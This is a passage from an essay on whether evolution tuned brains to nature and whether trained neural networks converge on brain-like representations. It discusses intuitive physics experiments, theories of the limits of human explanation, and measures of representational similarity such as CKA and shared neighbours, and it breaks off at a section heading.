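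*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* sets out the proof using entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The regulator responds to the system's state *s* with an action *r*, and the two together determine an outcome. A regulator is "good" if the entropy of the outcome is as low as possible. Suppose a room starts at 16, 18 or 20 degrees and a heater can add 0, 2 or 4. If the heater adds 4, 2 or 0 respectively, the room always ends up at 20 degrees and the entropy is zero. If the heater had two ways of adding 2 degrees, it could choose between them at random and the entropy would still be zero, but the simplest good regulator would always use the same one. Its action is therefore a fixed function of the state, *r* = h(*s*).

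The proof establishes no more than this, and the "model" is just the function h, which for the heater is a list of three instructions. The function can give the same response to many different states, and if doing nothing works best in every state, a regulator that does nothing counts as a model. The regulator in the theorem also responds directly to the state of the system, so it doesn't have to infer anything from incomplete evidence. "Good" means only that the outcome is predictable, so a heater that always brought the room to a stifling 35 degrees would do just as well. The theorem therefore can't rule out interface theory, because an animal that responds identically to 0 and 10 cans can be a good regulator. Yet the slogan has been very influential. *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* suggests that many of the 1,317 works that had cited the paper may have relied on its title.

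In the same essay, John Wentworth proposes a stronger version, in which the regulator receives evidence about the system, stores some of it and is given its goal only later. If the possible goals are varied enough that any difference in belief could call for a different action, the best regulator must store everything the evidence implies about the system's state. That stored information is much closer to what people usually mean by a model. But like the result of Berke and colleagues, this one depends on varied goals, and few animals have goals so varied that every detail matters.

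### The truths that bodies need

Some facts matter to nearly everything an animal does. A branch's distance, thickness and direction of movement matter whether the animal wants to climb it, eat from it or avoid hitting it. *Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024) argues that fitness depends on accurate perception in the case of spatial vision, because shortcuts cannot replace an accurate internal model of the surroundings.

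Perception may be accurate mostly about the relations between things. Edelman (2014), in *Varieties of perceptual truth and their possible evolutionary roots*, accepts Hoffman's premise that perception is an interface, but expects selection to favour accuracy about these relations. An animal can see correctly that one stone is larger than another even if nothing in its experience resembles a stone. The "veridical" colourings in the simulations are accurate in this way, since they preserve only the order of the amounts.

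Selection therefore plausibly gives animals with many goals a roughly accurate grasp of the shapes, distances, motions and quantities that affect what their bodies can do. Blindness to other things doesn't make perception false. The Psychonomic Society's *#interfacetheory* makes this point about X-rays, which people can't see but can detect with instruments. But selection doesn't ensure accuracy about distinctions that didn't affect survival. People's ancestors needed to know that a rock would support their weight and that a fire would burn them, but not whether the rock was solid throughout or mostly empty space, or whether heat was a fluid or the motion of particles.

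## From perceiving the world to explaining it

Blowfly neurons suit the contrasts around them, and rats are good at seeing the textures that vary most in nature, but neither animal does science. So evidence of sensory tuning can't establish the second premise of the four-premise argument, that the tuning extends from perception to explanation.

Suppose someone often drops stones from cliffs and wants to know how far a stone falls in a given time. She could remember many falls and fill in the gaps between them, which is *fitting* the world. She could have an *implicit model*, with her brain working out each fall from quantities such as height and speed, although she couldn't say how. Or she could *state an explanation*: a falling stone gains the same amount of speed every second, so the distance grows with the square of the time. Her predictions for ordinary cliffs might be equally good in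 all three cases. But other people can learn, criticise and reuse only a stated explanation, which is what the premise requires.

### Fitting without rules

In *Direct-fit to nature*, Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) argue that most of what the brain does is fitting. On their *direct-fit* view, the brain adjusts an enormous number of connections to match an enormous amount of experience, without learning the rules behind it. They estimate that a cubic millimetre of cortex has about 300 million adjustable connections, and the whole brain over 100 trillion.

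Statisticians call a model *over-parameterised* if it has many more adjustable numbers than the problem seems to need. According to textbooks, such a model will memorise its examples, including their random errors, and then fail on new cases. Hasson and colleagues argue that this happens mainly with narrow sets of examples. If the examples are dense and varied, and something discourages the model from fitting them too wildly, the model can handle a new case by comparing it with similar old ones, which is called *interpolation*. *Extrapolation* means predicting cases outside the range of the examples.

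The falling stone shows the difference. Ignoring air resistance, it falls 4.9 metres in one second, 19.6 in two and 44.1 in three. Someone who remembered only these distances and drew straight lines between them would be wrong by about 1.2 metres for a fall of 2.5 seconds. If they remembered the distance for every tenth of a second, the error between remembered points would never be much more than a centimetre. But the extra distances hardly help with a fall of six seconds. Extending the last straight line gives 118 metres with one-second intervals and 131 with tenth-of-a-second intervals, while the rule gives 176.

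Hasson and colleagues showed the same thing with a small network of about 180,600 adjustable weights. They trained it on 10,000 points from a regular wave, at positions between −5 and 5. It predicted new points in that range as well as the formula for the wave did, but it predicted badly between 5 and 15 on either side of zero. They then kept the wave in the middle and replaced it with an arbitrary curve outside. After training on 30,000 points from the whole range, the network predicted new points accurately throughout, whereas the formula worked only in the middle.

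They think the real world is often more like the second problem. People recognise faces very well, but nobody has a short formula for doing so. A network trained on 200 million images of 8 million people can recognise new faces almost perfectly. It would do much worse with East Asian faces if it had trained only on Western ones, and people with limited experience have the same weakness. A typical person knows about 5,000 faces, and on this view is an expert in the kind of faces they meet, without having discovered any general theory of faces.

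If the direct-fit view is right, a brain can suit nature extremely well without making sense of it, just as fish evolved a good shape for swimming without understanding how water flows. The view also casts doubt on neat rules that researchers find in brains. If an experimenter shows an animal stimuli that follow a simple rule, signs of the rule may appear in its neurons only because the stimuli contained it.

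However, Hasson and colleagues say that people also look for general rules, discover laws of nature and build mathematical systems, and that how a brain made of fitted connections does this is a central question for future research. In 2020, such abilities seemed to them out of reach for networks that only fit. Networks have since proved new theorems, so fitting may lead further towards rules than they expected. Their view implies that the success of perception doesn't support the second premise, but not that the premise is false.

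### What infants expect of objects

Many psychologists think that brains contain more structure than direct fit allows. Elizabeth Spelke argues that people are born with a few systems of *core knowledge* for understanding basic things such as objects and numbers. The main evidence comes from infants, who tend to look longer at events that violate their expectations, such as an object vanishing from behind a screen.

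*Functional neuroanatomy of intuitive physical inference* (Fischer, Mikhael and colleagues, 2016) summarises such studies. Infants of three or four months treat the world as made of separate, solid objects that continue to exist and move along unbroken paths. By five months most can tell a liquid from a solid by how it moves. At six or seven months they are sensitive to one object setting another in motion by hitting it, and by eight months they can tell which objects must be attached to each other for a structure to stay up. By their first birthday they roughly take into account an object's centre of mass when they judge whether a surface will support it.

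Adults still have these expectations. In *Electrophysiology Reveals That Intuitive Physics Guides Visual Tracking and Working Memory*, Balaban, Smith and colleagues (2024) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of adults watching objects pass behind a screen and sometimes appear or disappear impossibly. They conclude that physical expectations guide how people track objects and hold them in memory, even when people aren't asked to make judgements about physics.

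The order in which the abilities appear doesn't settle whether they are innate. Even a three-month-old has been awake for hundreds of hours, and Hasson and colleagues argue that there would be little evolutionary benefit in building in what a brain can easily learn from so much experience. A longer look doesn't mean that an infant has an explanation, either. It could come from an implicit model, or from a good fit to how objects usually behave. The knowledge also concerns solid things and liquids of the sizes that people handle, with no evidence of a head start with atoms, heat or disease, as one would expect if selection favoured accuracy about facts relevant to bodily needs.

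### Simulating a tower of blocks

The best-developed theory of an implicit model comes from Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*. They propose that the brain has something like the software that makes objects fall and collide in video games. The brain represents the shapes, positions and masses of the objects in a scene, and works out how they will move, one small time step at a time. Because a person can't see exactly where everything is, the brain runs several simulations with slightly different starting positions and small imagined forces, and combines the results.

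Given this uncertainty, people should expect delicately balanced towers to fall, and they do. A block resting on another tips over if more than half its width hangs past the edge. If it overhangs by 40%, but an observer's estimate is typically wrong by 20% of the width, it will fall in about 31% of the simulations. Suppose a tower of ten blocks has nine such joints, with the overhangs on alternating sides. If the joints fail independently in the simulations, at least one will give way in about 96% of them, although the real tower would stand.

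Battaglia and colleagues showed 13 people 60 computer-generated towers of ten blocks, six times each, and asked how likely each tower was to fall. The average judgements had a correlation of 0.92 with the predictions of the noisy simulations, but only 0.64 with what would really happen. People were right about 66% of the time. The variability of their answers suggested that each answer came from only three to seven simulations.

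The researchers had chosen the amounts of noise to fit this experiment, so the correlation of 0.92 is less impressive than it looks. But they kept the same values when they asked ten people which way similar towers would fall, and 89% of the average answers were within 45 degrees of the model's. The model also predicted people's answers well when some blocks were ten times as heavy as others, and when people had to imagine someone bumping a table and judge whether more red or yellow blocks would land on the floor. Rules based on visible features, such as the height of a tower, were consistently worse predictors.

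The main reply to the direct-fit view is that a simulation can answer many questions about the same scene. Battaglia and colleagues argue that a system without a model would need some way to choose the right features for each new question, and would have to cope with an enormous variety of scenes after learning from one person's limited experience. However, their experiments compared simulation with fairly simple rules, and a large network with dense experience would be harder to beat.

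Structured models and networks may also be more compatible than they seem. According to *Recurrent neural networks with explicit representation of dynamic latent variables*, networks that track hidden quantities can reproduce patterns in people's behaviour on a physical prediction task. A brain could acquire an implicit model by fitting data, if tracking those quantities improved its predictions.

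### Errors that a simulation should not make

Some mistakes are hard to reconcile with simulation. Ludwin-Peery and colleagues (2020), in *Broken Physics*, showed 60 people short videos of a sphere dropping towards a hole in the grass while a cannonball flew across the scene. The videos stopped before the two could meet. On average, people gave a 37.4% chance that the sphere would end up on the grass. When they later saw the same scene again, they gave a 44.7% chance that the cannonball would hit the sphere and the sphere would then end up on the grass.

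This is impossible, because every case of a hit followed by a landing on the grass is also a landing on the grass. If both happen in four out of ten simulations, the sphere must land on the grass in at least four. Someone who ran a few fresh simulations for each question might occasionally reverse the order by chance, but the reversal should not be consistent across many people. Two further experiments, with 180 and 100 people, found the same error with other wordings and other scenes.

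*Limits on Simulation Approaches in Intuitive Physics* (2021) reports two more failures, neither of which would occur in a video-game engine. People often lost track of which object was which, and often got the order of important events wrong when predicting how a scene would unfold.

Defenders reply that people save effort by simulating only part of a scene. Bass and colleagues (2022) suggest that people simulate only the objects they consider relevant, and tested this idea on the cannonball error. People who aren't asked about the cannonball may leave it out, so the sphere drops into the hole in their simulation. Mentioning the cannonball adds it to the simulation and makes the sphere seem more likely to land on the grass. This explanation is plausible, but like the resource-rational accounts of perception, it can explain many errors if the modeller decides afterwards what a person found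 relevant.

### Physical reasoning in the brain

Brain imaging shows where physical judgements happen, but less about how. Fischer and colleagues scanned 12 people as they watched videos of block towers. In some trials people judged where the blocks would land, and in others whether the tower had more blue or yellow blocks. Both tasks used the same videos and were about equally hard. Eleven regions in the frontal and parietal parts of the brain responded at least twice as strongly when people judged where the blocks would land as when they judged colour.

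That question also required people to imagine the future, so the researchers ran a second experiment in which both tasks required this. People watched two dots that either bounced like billiard balls or moved as if they were interacting socially, then predicted the path of a dot after it became invisible. Five of the eleven regions still responded more to the physical version. These five overlap with a general system for demanding tasks, especially the parts involved in planning actions and using tools. The brain therefore doesn't seem to have a part used only for physics, and the regions it does use for physics are closely connected with acting on objects.

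In *Invariant representations of mass in the human brain*, Schwettmann, Tenenbaum and Kanwisher found that activity in the same regions indicated how heavy an object was while people watched videos from which they could infer its mass. This is evidence that the brain has an implicit model and doesn't only analyse patterns of motion. But the brain could hold information about mass without running simulations with it, and *Invariant representation of physical stability in the human brain* leaves open how the brain runs such a model, if it does.

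The most detailed evidence comes from *A Unified World Model in Human Posterior Parietal Cortex* (Bougou, Pramod and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used electrodes implanted in two men with paralysed limbs, in the superior parietal lobule, one of the regions that imaging had identified. In one man, they could record separate units, each consisting of one neuron or a few neurons close together.

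He watched a cylinder roll towards a bowl, or a cube fly towards a mug, and either hit it or miss. Average firing differed between hits and misses about 400 milliseconds before contact. The researchers then trained a program to tell hits from misses in one kind of scene and tested it on the other. Using only units that had preferred physical tasks in earlier tests, the program succeeded from about 400 milliseconds before contact, with an initial accuracy of 72%. With units that had preferred the comparison tasks, it never did reliably better than chance.

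The same part of the brain was active when the man intended to touch or pull an object. Of 262 units tested in every task, 49 responded preferentially to physics, changed their firing before a possible contact and responded to intended actions. This three-way overlap was greater than expected by chance, but the overlap between physics and action alone was not.

The transfer between rolling and flying objects is evidence against the idea that the brain only remembers particular scenes. It is weaker evidence that the brain runs a simulation, because a signal that two paths are about to meet would be enough to produce the transfer, and Bougou and colleagues list step-by-step simulation as an open question. The recordings of separate units also come from one person and one small patch of cortex. Researchers also disagree about whether people use simulation to make physical predictions. *Dynamic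 tracking of objects in the macaque dorsomedial frontal cortex* describes a rival view, with some recent experimental support, that people rely on a simple and rather inflexible link between what they see and what they do.

### Catching a ball and drawing its path

People's untaught explanations of motion are often bad, which suggests that they lack an accurate implicit model or can't easily put it into words. Around 1980, the psychologist Michael McCloskey and his colleagues asked students to imagine a ball shot through a coiled tube lying flat on a table. Once the ball leaves the tube, it rolls in a straight line because nothing pushes it sideways, but 51% of the students predicted that it would keep curving.

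Many people said the ball had acquired a force or momentum that gradually wears off, which is close to the medieval theory of *impetus*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Naive physics* reported at the time that many students who had completed a physics course made such mistakes.

The error doesn't seem to be present from the start. In *Development of intuitive theories of motion*, Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt (1986) gave the tube problem to children aged 4 to 12 and to college students. The youngest children did as well as the college students. School-age children made more mistakes, possibly because they were starting to form general theories about motion, which are often wrong at first.

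Dye (2013) explores another explanation, that people misapply a correct observation. A person who runs out of a spiral maze tends to keep curving, and people may expect a ball to do the same. If so, they make the mistake because their expectations fit the way living things move well, but they don't see that balls are different.

Some psychologists instead attribute the errors to how the questions are asked. *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories*, by Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson (1985), reports that adults recognise the correct path more reliably when they see the ball moving. *Invariant representations in abstract concept grounding* describes people's predictions of motion as nearly optimal for most purposes. That may be true of catching and avoiding things, but it may not be true of explaining motion to somebody else.

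Smith, Battaglia and Vul, in *Different Physical Intuitions Exist Between Tasks, Not Domains*, tested this difference by giving 32 students the same problem in three forms. A ball swings on a cord, the cord is cut, and the ball falls. In one task the students moved a bucket to catch the ball, and in another they chose when to cut the cord so that the ball would land in a fixed bucket. They couldn't see the ball fall in either task. Finally, they drew the falling ball's path on four diagrams.

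The researchers compared how the students caught and released the ball with the predictions of a noisy Newtonian model and four mistaken theories, such as that the ball drops straight down. The Newtonian model was the best fit for 24 of the 32 students (75%). But only 7 students (22%) drew paths that were even roughly Newtonian, and only 2 got all four diagrams right. Of the 24 whose catching and releasing fitted the Newtonian model, 5 drew roughly Newtonian paths. None of the 8 whose catching and releasing fitted a mistaken theory drew the paths that theory predicts.

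In a second experiment, 67 other students drew the path on a computer, and about half of them first watched the ball swing. Seeing the swing changed their estimates of the ball's speed but didn't make them use better principles. Watching a complete motion may help people reject a wrong answer, as in Kaiser's experiment, without helping them produce the right one.

The drawing task always came last and involved only four diagrams, so its details are less certain than those of the other tasks. The students may also have caught the ball by interpolating from a lifetime of experience with falling objects, without any model of gravity. Either way, most of these people could deal with a motion without being able to explain it. This is strong evidence that explanation doesn't come automatically with well-tuned perception and action.

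### Old intuitions in trained scientists

Education corrects many of these mistakes, but it doesn't seem to erase the intuitions behind them. In 2012 Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel asked students to judge scientific statements as quickly as possible. Some statements fit both science and intuition, like "the moon goes around the Earth", while others fit only science, like "the Earth goes around the sun". The students were slower and less accurate with the second kind, even in subjects they had learned about many years before.

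Professional scientists show similar effects. In 2009 Robert Goldberg and Sharon Thompson-Schill found that even biology professors took longer to classify plants as living things than to classify animals. In 2013 Deborah Kelemen and colleagues asked physical scientists at leading American universities to judge statements that give nature a false purpose, such as that trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe. The scientists accepted more of these statements when they had to answer quickly.

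People also overestimate how much they can explain. In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and then to write out how these worked. Most lowered their ratings after trying. A feeling of understanding is therefore poor evidence that someone has an explanation.

Scientists can still understand their subjects. A biology professor knows that plants are alive. But scientists evidently reach some of their best explanations by overriding intuition, and they have to keep overriding it afterwards. This would be surprising if evolved intuition led naturally to correct science.

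### How far human explanation can reach

Long before these experiments, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce pointed out in lectures in 1903 that a physicist who meets a new phenomenon could propose trillions of trillions of hypotheses, yet usually gets close to the right one within about a dozen guesses. Picking one hypothesis out of a trillion trillion takes about 80 bits of information. Peirce concluded that people must have an instinct for guessing right, much as a newly hatched chick knows how to peck for food. He thought this instinct grew out of animal instincts, since finding food requires some practical grasp of space and force.

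This is close to the second premise, and the puzzle is real. Evidence can eliminate wrong hypotheses, but somebody has to think of the right one first. However, physicists start from theories, analogies and mathematical forms that earlier scientists left behind, rather than choosing at random from everything conceivable, and that starting point may supply many of the 80 bits. Peirce's count also leaves out the centuries in which nobody made the right guess. The theory of impetus and the theory that heat is a fluid seemed natural to very intelligent people.

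The zoologist Konrad Lorenz gave the idea a Darwinian form in 1941. Immanuel Kant had held that the mind brings basic categories such as space, time and cause to experience rather than learning them from it. Lorenz agreed that individuals don't learn these categories, but argued that they evolved through natural selection. In his view, a person's categories suit the world before any experience of it, just as a foal's hoof suits the steppe before the foal is born. Philosophers call this approach *evolutionary epistemology*.

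Lorenz's argument supports the idea that the brain is partly tuned to nature, but it also implies a limit. A hoof suits the steppe but not the sea, and evolved categories should likewise suit only the world in which they evolved. The philosopher Gerhard Vollmer later called this world the *mesocosm*, the range of sizes, speeds and degrees of complexity that people deal with in ordinary life. As this account predicts, relativity and quantum mechanics conflict with common sense about time and causes. Yet people discovered both theories, so they can explain things beyond the reach of their inherited categories.

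Noam Chomsky drew a more pessimistic conclusion from biology. He distinguished *problems*, which people have the mental equipment to solve, from *mysteries*, which they don't. A rat can learn many mazes but can't learn one that requires it to turn at every prime-numbered junction, because it can't form the concept of a prime number. Chomsky thinks people have a capacity for forming scientific theories, and that any capacity rich enough to find some theories quickly must be badly suited to finding others. He regards it as luck when the theories it produces are true, since natural selection didn't favour ancestors who could do physics.

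The philosopher Colin McGinn turned this into a definition in 1989. A mind is *cognitively closed* to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can't lead it to understand that theory. McGinn argued that human minds are closed to the correct account of how the brain produces consciousness. Critics such as Daniel Dennett reply that the comparison with animals fails because people have language. People can understand questions about consciousness, whereas a rat can't even ask about prime numbers. But understanding a question doesn't guarantee being able to understand the answer, so Dennett's point makes closure less likely without ruling it out.

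The physicist David Deutsch takes the opposite position in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), arguing that people are *universal explainers*, able to understand anything that any being could understand. His argument depends on the fact that any general-purpose computer can carry out every computation that another can, given enough time and memory. If understanding is a kind of computation, and a person with pencil and paper is a general-purpose computer, then another mind could surpass people only in speed and memory, and machines can supply more of both.

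Deutsch also argues that good explanations are *hard to vary*. Elton (2020), in *Applying Deutsch's concept of good explanations to artificial intelligence and neuroscience*, describes Deutsch's example of the seasons. In an ancient Greek myth, winter comes when the goddess Demeter is sad. Anyone could replace her with another god, or change her moods to suit different weather, so the myth explains nothing. In the modern account, the seasons follow from the tilt of the Earth's axis, and hardly any part of the account could change without spoiling the result. Deutsch thinks that this is why good explanations have *reach*, the ability to predict things that nobody has yet observed.

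The argument for universal explainers is weakest in its step from computing to understanding. A person could follow a program's instructions by hand for years without knowing what the program was for. Deutsch would probably reply that understanding means running the right program, but nobody yet knows what that program is, or whether a human brain could acquire it in every case. Time and memory also matter more than he allows if explanations have to be ones humans can understand. Someone who reads 200 words a minute for eight hours a day gets through about 35 million words a year. An explanation that could not be made shorter than that would be beyond one person's grasp, even if people could understand it in principle.

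The historical record can't show which of these views is right. A problem may be unsolved only because no one has had the right idea yet, so failure isn't evidence of closure unless it is very persistent. Success isn't evidence of universality either, because if people could understand only some truths, those are the ones they would have discovered.

Deutsch's position, the most optimistic about how much humans can understand, also doesn't depend on the premise that evolution tuned the brain to nature. Elton, who develops this position, proposes that the brain has two learning systems. One works much like an artificial network and handles most perception and movement, and the other is creative and produces explanations that are hard to vary. If this is right, natural statistics could have shaped the system for perception very closely, but we could infer little from that about the system for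 explanation.

### Notation, instruments and teaching

Human brains have been much the same for far longer than people have had science. Modern humans appeared roughly 300,000 years ago, writing about 5,000 years ago and calculus about 350 years ago. If evolved tuning were enough to produce correct explanations of nature, such explanations should have appeared much earlier and in many more places.

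Another answer is that science comes mostly from tools that people invented and passed on, which help them do things they are otherwise bad at. Galileo's study of falling bodies is an example. A falling stone moves too fast for anyone to measure by eye, so he slowed the motion by rolling balls down a gentle slope, and measured the time by weighing water that ran out of a vessel. He could then write down distances and times as numbers and compare them. The ball rolled one unit of distance in one unit of time, four units in two, and nine units in three. Writing down the numbers made this pattern obvious, though it is almost impossible to see by watching the ball.

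Through teaching, students can now learn in a few weeks what people failed to work out over thousands of years of throwing things. Hasson and colleagues observe that a brain can rapidly learn from other people what earlier generations took a long time to discover. Scientists also make use of many people's mistakes. Karl Popper and the psychologist Donald Campbell compared the growth of science to natural selection, with guesses taking the place of mutations and criticism that of death. On that account, people don't need Peirce's instinct for guessing right if they guess often and have good ways to find their errors.

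Defenders of evolved tuning can fairly reply that only human brains can use such tools. The tools also have to suit the people who use them. Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen proposed in 2007 that reading and arithmetic take over brain circuits that evolved for other purposes, and that this limits the forms writing and numerals can have. In 2006 Mark Changizi and colleagues found that the shapes most common in the world's writing systems are also the most common in natural scenes. Graphs work for a similar reason, since they turn a relation between quantities into a line people can see.

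So evolved perception contributes to science, but indirectly. For example, it helps people read a graph of radioactive decay but gives them no intuition about atoms. This is a much weaker claim than the second premise. The experiments with towers, tubes and pendulums can't establish that premise, because they don't compare natural systems with equally complex artificial ones.

The four-premise argument can survive in a changed form with the weaker claim. People may still be able to understand systems that seem very strange to them, as they did with quantum mechanics, because they can keep inventing new tools. But a brain's fit to natural statistics doesn't guarantee that they will find the right tool for a particular system, or find it soon. They also can't find a simple explanation unless one exists. Falling stones follow a short rule, which people found once they had clocks and numbers.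 If Hasson and colleagues are right that recognising faces follows no short rule, better tools may help people describe how a brain or a network does it, but people won't find a formula as simple as Galileo's.

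## Whether trained networks and brains form similar representations

The third of the argument's four premises is that networks trained on data from the natural world pick up the same structure as people do. Researchers can test this by showing the same pictures or sentences to a network and to a person in a scanner, then comparing the activity. But no unit in the network corresponds to a particular neuron. Even two networks with the same design and training data will arrange their units differently if they start from different random weights. Researchers therefore have to compare the activity indirectly, and much of the disagreement about convergence comes from how they do it.

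### Three ways to compare

Researchers most often compare networks with brains by using the network's activity to predict the brain's. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 recent studies that compared language models with brain activity recorded by functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow, and 22 of them used this method. Researchers give people and a network the same text, then find the weighted sum of the network's activity that best matches the response of each small piece of brain. The correlation between predicted and real responses is the *brain score*. A high score shows that the network contains information that the brain also has, but not that the two organise it in the same way, because the weighted sum can rely on a few useful units and leave out thousands of others.

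The second method compares tables of similarities. For each system, researchers calculate how alike its responses are to every pair of stimuli, and then check whether the two tables agree. Neuroscientists call this representational similarity analysis. AI researchers often use a related measure, *centred kernel alignment* (CKA). If each row of X and Y holds the two systems' responses to one stimulus, with the average response subtracted, the linear version is

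CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It equals 1 when one system's responses are a rotated or rescaled copy of the other's.

The third method counts shared neighbours. For each stimulus *i*, researchers find the *k* stimuli that each system treats as most similar to it. If these sets are Nₐ(*i*) and N_b(*i*), the score for that stimulus is

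s(*i*) = |Nₐ(*i*) ∩ N_b(*i*)| / *k*,

the fraction of neighbours that the two systems have in common. The overall score is the average over all stimuli.

Suppose that two systems place six pictures at these points on a line:

| | Cat | Dog | Oak | Pine | Car | Van |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 30 | 31 |
| System B | 0 | 1 | 30 | 31 | 10 | 11 |

In both systems, the cat's nearest neighbour is the dog, the oak's is the pine and the car's is the van, so with *k* = 1 the neighbour score is 1, against 0.2 by chance. But system A puts the animals closer to the trees than to the vehicles, and system B does the reverse, so the correlation between the two tables of distances is only 0.04. With *k* = 2 the neighbour score falls to 0.5, against 0.4 by chance. Two researchers could therefore study the same pair of systems and report either perfect agreement or almost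 none, depending on which measure they used.

### Why separate systems might converge

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that networks with different designs, tasks and kinds of data are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In the hypothesis, photographs and sentences are like those shadows, and a network that learns from enough of them gradually recovers the reality that produced them.

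Huh and colleagues give several reasons to expect representations to converge. Each new task rules out some representations, so fewer remain for a network that performs many tasks. A larger network is also more likely to reach the best representation, whereas small networks reach different approximations to it. They accept that differences between the senses limit convergence. Touch can convey the shape of an object but not its colour, so a system that learned only by touch might never fully converge with one that learned from photographs.

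Cao and Yamins (2021) apply the argument about tasks to brains in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*. Their *contravariance principle* is that harder tasks have fewer solutions. They call task A harder than task B if everything that solves A also solves B. For example, many kinds of network can tell two simple shapes apart on a plain grey background, but far fewer can sort real photographs into a thousand categories. So if a brain and a network can both do the harder task, they probably do it in similar ways.

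This argument is right that a hard task narrows down what a system does, but the task limits how the system does it much less. For example, there are 16 possible rules for turning two yes-or-no inputs into a yes-or-no answer. Each time the task fixes the answer for one of the four possible pairs of inputs, it halves the number of rules left, so fixing all four leaves only one. Suppose that rule is to answer yes when exactly one input is yes. One system could check that at least one input is yes and that they are not both yes. Another could look for "yes, no" and then for "no, yes". The two systems would always give the same answer by different steps.

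Cao and Yamins allow for this by expecting similarity only in the respects that matter to the task. They also accept that brains face limits on energy and growth that networks don't, and that evolution may have reached one of several good solutions by accident. Their main evidence is that networks trained only to label photographs predicted the responses of neurons in several visual areas of monkeys' brains. Untrained networks did worse, and so did layers of the trained networks that corresponded to a different area from the one being predicted. Cao and Yamins think this would be close to miraculous if the networks had nothing important in common with the brain.

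The natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world has simple summaries, which people use and other learners will find too. On this view, convergence comes from the world rather than from the task. In *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, John Wentworth gives the example of balls bouncing in a box. Tiny uncertainties about their positions grow until the positions are useless for prediction. Only the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box remain useful, so any system that predicts the box's later behaviour has little else to learn.

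Each of the three claims needs its own evidence. Wentworth tested the first, about simple summaries, in a follow-up simulation of a random network of influences. For two distant groups of 110 variables, between 3 and 10 numbers captured nearly all the information one group gave about the other. This supports the first claim, but it doesn't test the second, because people have no concepts for the parts of a random network.

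Differences between cultures are a problem for that second claim. Traditional Pacific navigators keep track of a journey by picturing a third island, sometimes an imaginary one, moving against the stars. Anthropologists who were used to maps found this very hard to understand. The LessWrong essay *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* therefore separates a "unique" version of the hypothesis, with one natural set of concepts, from a "useful" version, in which learners choose from a fairly small set of good ones. The navigators are evidence against only the unique version. The useful version is enough for the four-premise argument, provided people can learn concepts they don't already use.

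In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) describe the evidence for the third claim as mixed. Image networks often develop similar features. But when Chan and two other colleagues trained small networks on a problem from abstract algebra, the networks learned different representations in different orders, even with the same design and sequence of examples. Algebra problems are not natural data, so this result is stronger evidence against convergence in general than against convergence on the structure of nature.

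### Agreement between networks

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks and found that the ones that performed best on a wide range of tasks had the most similar representations, while the weak ones' varied. They then gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision networks and the pictures' captions to language models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more often the captions it represented similarly belonged to pictures that the vision networks also represented similarly.

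The trend is striking, but the overlap is small. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 0.135 for one pair of networks with *k* = 10, which means that the two networks shared, on average, between one and two of a picture's ten nearest neighbours. By chance, they would share about 0.1 on average.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of the apparent convergence comes from the size of the networks. Even unrelated sets of responses have a CKA above zero, and it rises roughly with the number of units divided by the number of stimuli, so wide networks look similar by chance. Depth also raises the score, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 12 layers give 144 chances of a lucky match, and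 two with 40 layers give 1,600.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the pictures, and redo the comparison each time. They then set a threshold τ, the score that only about 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed. If *s* is the raw score with the captions unshuffled and 1 is the highest possible score, the calibrated score is (*s* − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if *s* is below τ. For example, a raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.20.

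They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and they found no systematic increase with model size. For shared neighbours, the correlation stayed at about 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which things are near each other but not on the overall arrangement. Systems A and B in the table are an extreme case of this.

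In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) offer an explanation based on a model in which a network represents each thing as a sum of its attributes. A cat and a dog share so many attributes that they end up close together in any good network. Whether animals are closer to trees or to vehicles depends on how much weight a network gives to attributes such as being alive or being able to move, which may vary with training. In support of the model, they used a method related to sparse coding to split networks' activity into separate attributes, and found that the attributes often agreed better across networks than the original activity did.

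Koepke and colleagues doubt that vision and language networks agree closely even about which items are neighbours. In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other car. In a much larger collection, the nearest neighbour in a vision network might be a car photographed from the same angle, while in a language model it might be a caption about the same make of car. When they expanded the collection to 15 million pictures, the score for agreement between vision and language on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Scores for pairs of networks that both used pictures, or both used text, remained stable as the collection grew. The score for vision and language also remained stable when the neighbourhood was kept at 1% of the collection.

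This is a severe test, because a caption leaves out most of what is in a photograph, and a language model can't recover details such as an angle that the caption doesn't mention. However, neither richer captions nor stronger language models closed the gap. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1% of the collection, so the "local" agreement that survived calibration may be agreement about broad categories. The networks that Koepke and colleagues tested apparently all distinguish cars from trees, but differ in which cars they represent as most alike.

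### Agreement with brains

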